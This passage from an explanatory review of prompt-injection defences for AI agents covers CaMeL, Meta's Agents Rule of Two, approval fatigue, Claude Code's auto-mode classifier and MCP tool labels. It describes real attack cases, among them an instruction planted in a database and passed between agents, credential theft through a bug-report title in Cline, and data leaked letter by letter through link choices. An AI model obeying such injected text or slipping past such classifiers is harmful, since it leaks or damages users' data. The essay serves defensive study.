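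*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the labels but gives the agent a way to continue when a check fails. The agent might get permission for that exact call, or read the untrusted text in a temporary copy of the conversation that can return only an answer from a fixed set. Agents using this system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

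### When agents pass text to one another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched records from a database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The researchers asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, but they had planted an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address.

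The first two agents correctly treated the records as untrusted data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. The third agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program. The researchers ran this test without security policies, but a policy on recipients might not have helped, since the privileged model had written the address into the program as if the user had supplied it.

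Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. With better models, these designs may therefore reduce completion rates less, even if the guarantee is no stronger. But multi-CaMeL works only if every agent in the system follows it, which is hard to ensure when agents from different companies exchange tasks over A2A.

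### What the proofs cover

CaMeL's guarantees depend on its interpreter, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in it. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich", changes it to "poor" if the user's bank balance is low, and sends an email if the variable is still "rich". When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never records that the variable depends on the balance. The program then sends the email, which reveals that the balance is high. This is hard to exploit because an attacker cannot write the program, but a system that promises a guarantee should not have such gaps. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that secret data cannot affect what an outsider sees, except through whether the program finishes. Endorsing untrusted data does not weaken this protection.

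Fixed benchmarks are unlikely to expose gaps like these. Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have tested CaMeL and similar defences mostly on attacks written before those defences existed. Earlier defences looked strong in the same kind of test until adaptive attacks broke them. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Their attack was written to deceive the model that updates those rules. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. This is mildly encouraging, but they tested only one handwritten attack on a small model.

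Defining what a secure agent should guarantee is also hard. A user may want an assistant to share their free times with anyone who requests a meeting, but a rule that private data must never affect what outsiders see would forbid this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys injected text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they could not learn from the imaginary one. By this standard, an injection that makes the assistant send a password reset code causes a leak. An injection that makes it send the user's calendar availability does no harm, because the attacker could have got that by asking for a meeting.

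Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted data. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker cannot learn anything from the timing of messages. This rule is close to a formal version of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle, and it has the same drawback, since an agent under it could not email Bob after reading the notes. Dongol's framework does not cover agents that choose each step as they go, because they have no fixed plan for the imaginary agent to follow.

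## The view that an agent's powers should be limited

McKerchar reports in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, that no mainstream agent product has adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern. McKerchar's examples include Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent.

On 31 October 2025 Meta published a rule that developers can apply to the agents they already have. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) concerns what an agent can do in one session, which lasts until the agent starts afresh with none of the earlier text in its input. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta argues, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

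- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state (alter something outside the conversation) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find "another reliable means of validation".

On this view, an attacker needs a way to get instructions to the agent, something valuable the agent can reach, and a way to take or damage it. If ordinary software removes any one of these, the worst attacks should fail even when the model follows the injected instructions.

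### From the lethal trifecta to the Rule of Two

Meta drew on Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak its user's data, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did in the EchoLeak case. GitHub's MCP server combined them in a single tool, which could read public bug reports written by anyone, read private code, and publish proposed changes containing that code.

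The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent that deletes files or pays a false invoice can harm its user without sending the attacker any information. Meta's property [C] includes such actions. Willison (2025) welcomed the addition in *New prompt injection papers* and called the rule the best practical advice available while no one had a reliable defence against injection.

### An email assistant under the rule

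Meta's main example is an assistant that summarises new mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam email could make it collect private messages and forward them. The losses in the last column follow from the restriction Meta describes for each permitted pair.

| Pair | Restriction | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| [B] and [C] | The assistant reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from strangers, including new customers |
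| [A] and [C] | It has no access to sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment | Nearly everything, since it cannot use the real inbox |
| [A] and [B] | It sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to new people, or the time it takes to check drafts |

Most people would probably want only the last version. But it limits the assistant's ability to communicate without removing it, so its safety depends a lot on how the developer restricts it. Meta lists phishing messages to the user's friends among the possible attacks, and an assistant that can write freely to trusted recipients could still send them.

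Letting an agent send email may be unsafe even if the only recipient is its own user. Willison (2026) reports in his running notes, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval. Opening such an email could load images from an outside site, and the image requests could send an attacker download links for the user's files. CaMeL's policies offer finer control over these data flows.

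### Changing powers during a task

An agent can also move from one pair to another within a session. In Meta's example, the agent first does research on the open web without access to internal systems. The software then switches off the agent's ability to communicate and gives it access to those systems.

The switch has to be one-way because the web pages remain in the model's input, and an instruction planted in one of them could take effect as soon as the agent could communicate again. Dongol's proof relied on a similar precaution.

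Starting a new session clears the old text from the model's input unless something carries it over. Many agents save notes for later use. McKerchar warns that a poisoned note will load in every future session, and advises companies to log each write to an agent's memory as a security event.

### What counts as trustworthy or sensitive

A trustworthy sender can pass on an attacker's text without knowing it. In July 2026 Willison described an attack on Microsoft Word by Håkon Måløy. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot alter the user's draft and copy the instructions into it. Anyone who later used that draft as source material could spread them further. An email assistant that read only mail from close friends would still accept such a document if a friend attached it.

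In Meta's example of a coding agent, a filter screens everything the agent reads by who originally wrote it, and a person reviews material that may have been blocked by mistake. This protects better than checking the sender, but it requires authorship records that most organisations probably don't have for most of their files.

It can be just as hard to tell what is sensitive. Two days after Meta published the rule, Willison (2025) objected in *Prompt injection* to its diagram, which labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe". He wrote that such an agent can do harm without any private data, but that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] could change only things that don't matter to the user's security,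 such as those inside a sandbox (an environment sealed off from real systems). Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it requires developers to know every system that matters. This proved difficult for the makers of Cline, a coding tool, in early 2026. They used an agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit, and allowed it to run commands. The agent did not hold the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, so a developer could easily have concluded that it lacked [B], but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that did hold them. The researcher Adnan Khan showed how an injection in a bug report's title could exploit this link to steal the credentials. Before Cline had dealt with Khan's report, an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version that installed another program on users' machines.

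Meta does not present the rule as complete protection. An injection can still put false information in the agent's answer, and the rule does not replace the older principle of giving software only the access it needs. Meta also mentions that a user may blindly confirm a warning, which is a serious problem because the rule relies on human approval whenever an agent needs all three properties.

### How often people approve bad actions

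Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

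These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, since it was promoting a replacement for human approval. Its figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of such requests, but most of the commands are presumably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some will have wanted a different plan, but the higher rejection rate suggests that people pay attention to some kinds of request. McKerchar recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking people only about rare and irreversible ones.

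Despite these reservations, the experiment is strong evidence that frequent requests for approval give poor protection. An agent could formally comply with the Rule of Two even if its user stopped only about one in seven dangerous actions.

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses an AI classifier to check each action. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But this test is weak evidence about the classifier, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without it. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, and nobody had revised them to beat auto mode.

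Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The attack led the agent to run a malicious file from a downloaded archive, and in a few runs auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the malicious program. As Willison later acknowledged, this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never obeyed instructions from the attacker. But it shows that the classifier can miss actions a determined attacker has set up. Auto mode appears to be a better check than a tired user, but it is not the reliable validation Meta had in mind.

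### Tools that are harmless only on their own

The Rule of Two applies to the whole agent, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it easy to assemble an agent from tools that nobody has considered together. A tool that searches email brings in untrusted text and private data. A tool that opens web pages brings in untrusted text and a way to send data out. Each tool satisfies the rule alone, but an agent with both has all three properties. MCP's maintainers (2026) wrote in March that the risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". They cite a demonstrated attack that used text in a calendar event against an agent with a calendar tool and a separate tool for running code.

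Meta suggested labelling each tool with which of the three properties it involves. The software running the agent could then allow a call, refuse it or ask for approval, depending on what the agent had already done. Tim Kellogg proposed a simpler version in November 2025, with one colour for tools that expose the agent to untrusted instructions and another for tools that take critical actions. He labelled about 200 tools with a language model's help, so the work seems manageable for a single company.

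The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had not adopted anything equivalent by late November 2026. Since March 2025 it has had optional labels for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. None of them covers access to private data. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted labels for trust and sensitivity. Their draft is one of six proposals before an MCP interest group that can make recommendations but not decisions. MCP's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July revision, lists no change to the labels, and the MCP index of accepted and final proposals contains none of the six.

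Tool labels would mainly help honest developers. A malicious server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the Model Context Protocol maintainers advise developers to use network controls or sandboxes wherever they need a guarantee. If the labels are accurate, though, the software could detect that an agent has read untrusted content and apply stricter rules for the rest of the session.

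The problem is harder with A2A. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a principle called "opaque execution", which lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools. A sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation lists an agent's name, skills and accepted formats but has no field for the properties in Meta's rule, so A2A also seems to have nothing like Meta's suggestion. An agent that reads strangers' mail but cannot send any might pass a request to another company's agent that can, and neither company would see that the two agents together had all three properties.

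### Blocking the route to a dangerous action

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) allows an agent to keep all three properties and focuses on the moment when they become dangerous. It argues that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring and worked 50% of the time in testing. A filter would struggle to catch such a message because it would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context.

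OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the employee, so the employer's software limits how much any customer can receive. OpenAI advises developers to identify each "source", through which an attacker can influence the agent, and each "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, and to make sure that nothing harmful passes unnoticed from a source to a sink.

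ChatGPT's link check applies this to web addresses, which can carry data as well as a destination. An attacker might inject an instruction to open an address on the attacker's site with the user's private information added to the end, then read that information in the site's records. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of approved sites is not enough, because those sites may redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

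OpenAI instead checks whether an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found the exact address on the public web. If it has, the agent can load the page automatically. Otherwise the agent looks for another page, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI claims only that this prevents unnoticed leaks through the address. The page may still contain false information or further injections.

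Such rules can have gaps. Anthropic let Claude open addresses that came from the user, from search results or from pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links from opened pages, using a site that had a separate link for each letter. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic has since removed that permission. A similar trick might in principle work against OpenAI's check if the crawler had already recorded the attacker's pages, because an agent's choice of which public page to open can also convey information.

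### Products that do not fit the rule

Several popular kinds of agent cannot meet the Rule of Two without constant supervision. A browser agent logged in to its user's accounts, for example, reads untrusted pages, has access to private data and can submit forms. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it offered a logged-out mode that removes access to the user's accounts, and recommended the logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. On sensitive sites, the agent was supposed to pause if the user stopped watching. Willison tried this on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent carried on after he switched to another application.

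Unattended coding has the same difficulty, because the agent often reads outside code and documentation, works on private code and runs commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and 25% of interactive sessions were already starting with approval requests bypassed. Vorwerck (2026) says in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. A coding agent could meet the rule by running in a sandbox with no credentials and tight limits on network access, which is close to what Rehberger recommends, but it then couldn't do some of the work people want from it.

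Meta conceded in 2025 that background agents would be hard to fit into the Rule of Two, and hoped that other AI systems might eventually supervise them. Its own products have not always followed the rule. In June 2026 Willison reported that attackers had taken over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link them to a new email address. This was hardly a prompt injection, since the attackers made the request directly. But the assistant took requests from anyone, had access to accounts and could change them, so the rule would have required a reliable check before the assistant acted.

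Companies that sell such agents can point out that Meta intended the rule to last only until models could reliably detect and refuse injections. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company could have titled its auto mode post "defeating the lethal trifecta". This optimism has some independent support. In a public challenge reported in June 2026, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, and all failed. Willison was impressed but still would not use such an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

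OpenAI seems to share some of this caution. In June 2026 it began offering Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outgoing network requests to limit the ways an injection can send data out. Its security chief said that people at higher risk would find the mode worth the loss of features, but that it was not meant for everyone.
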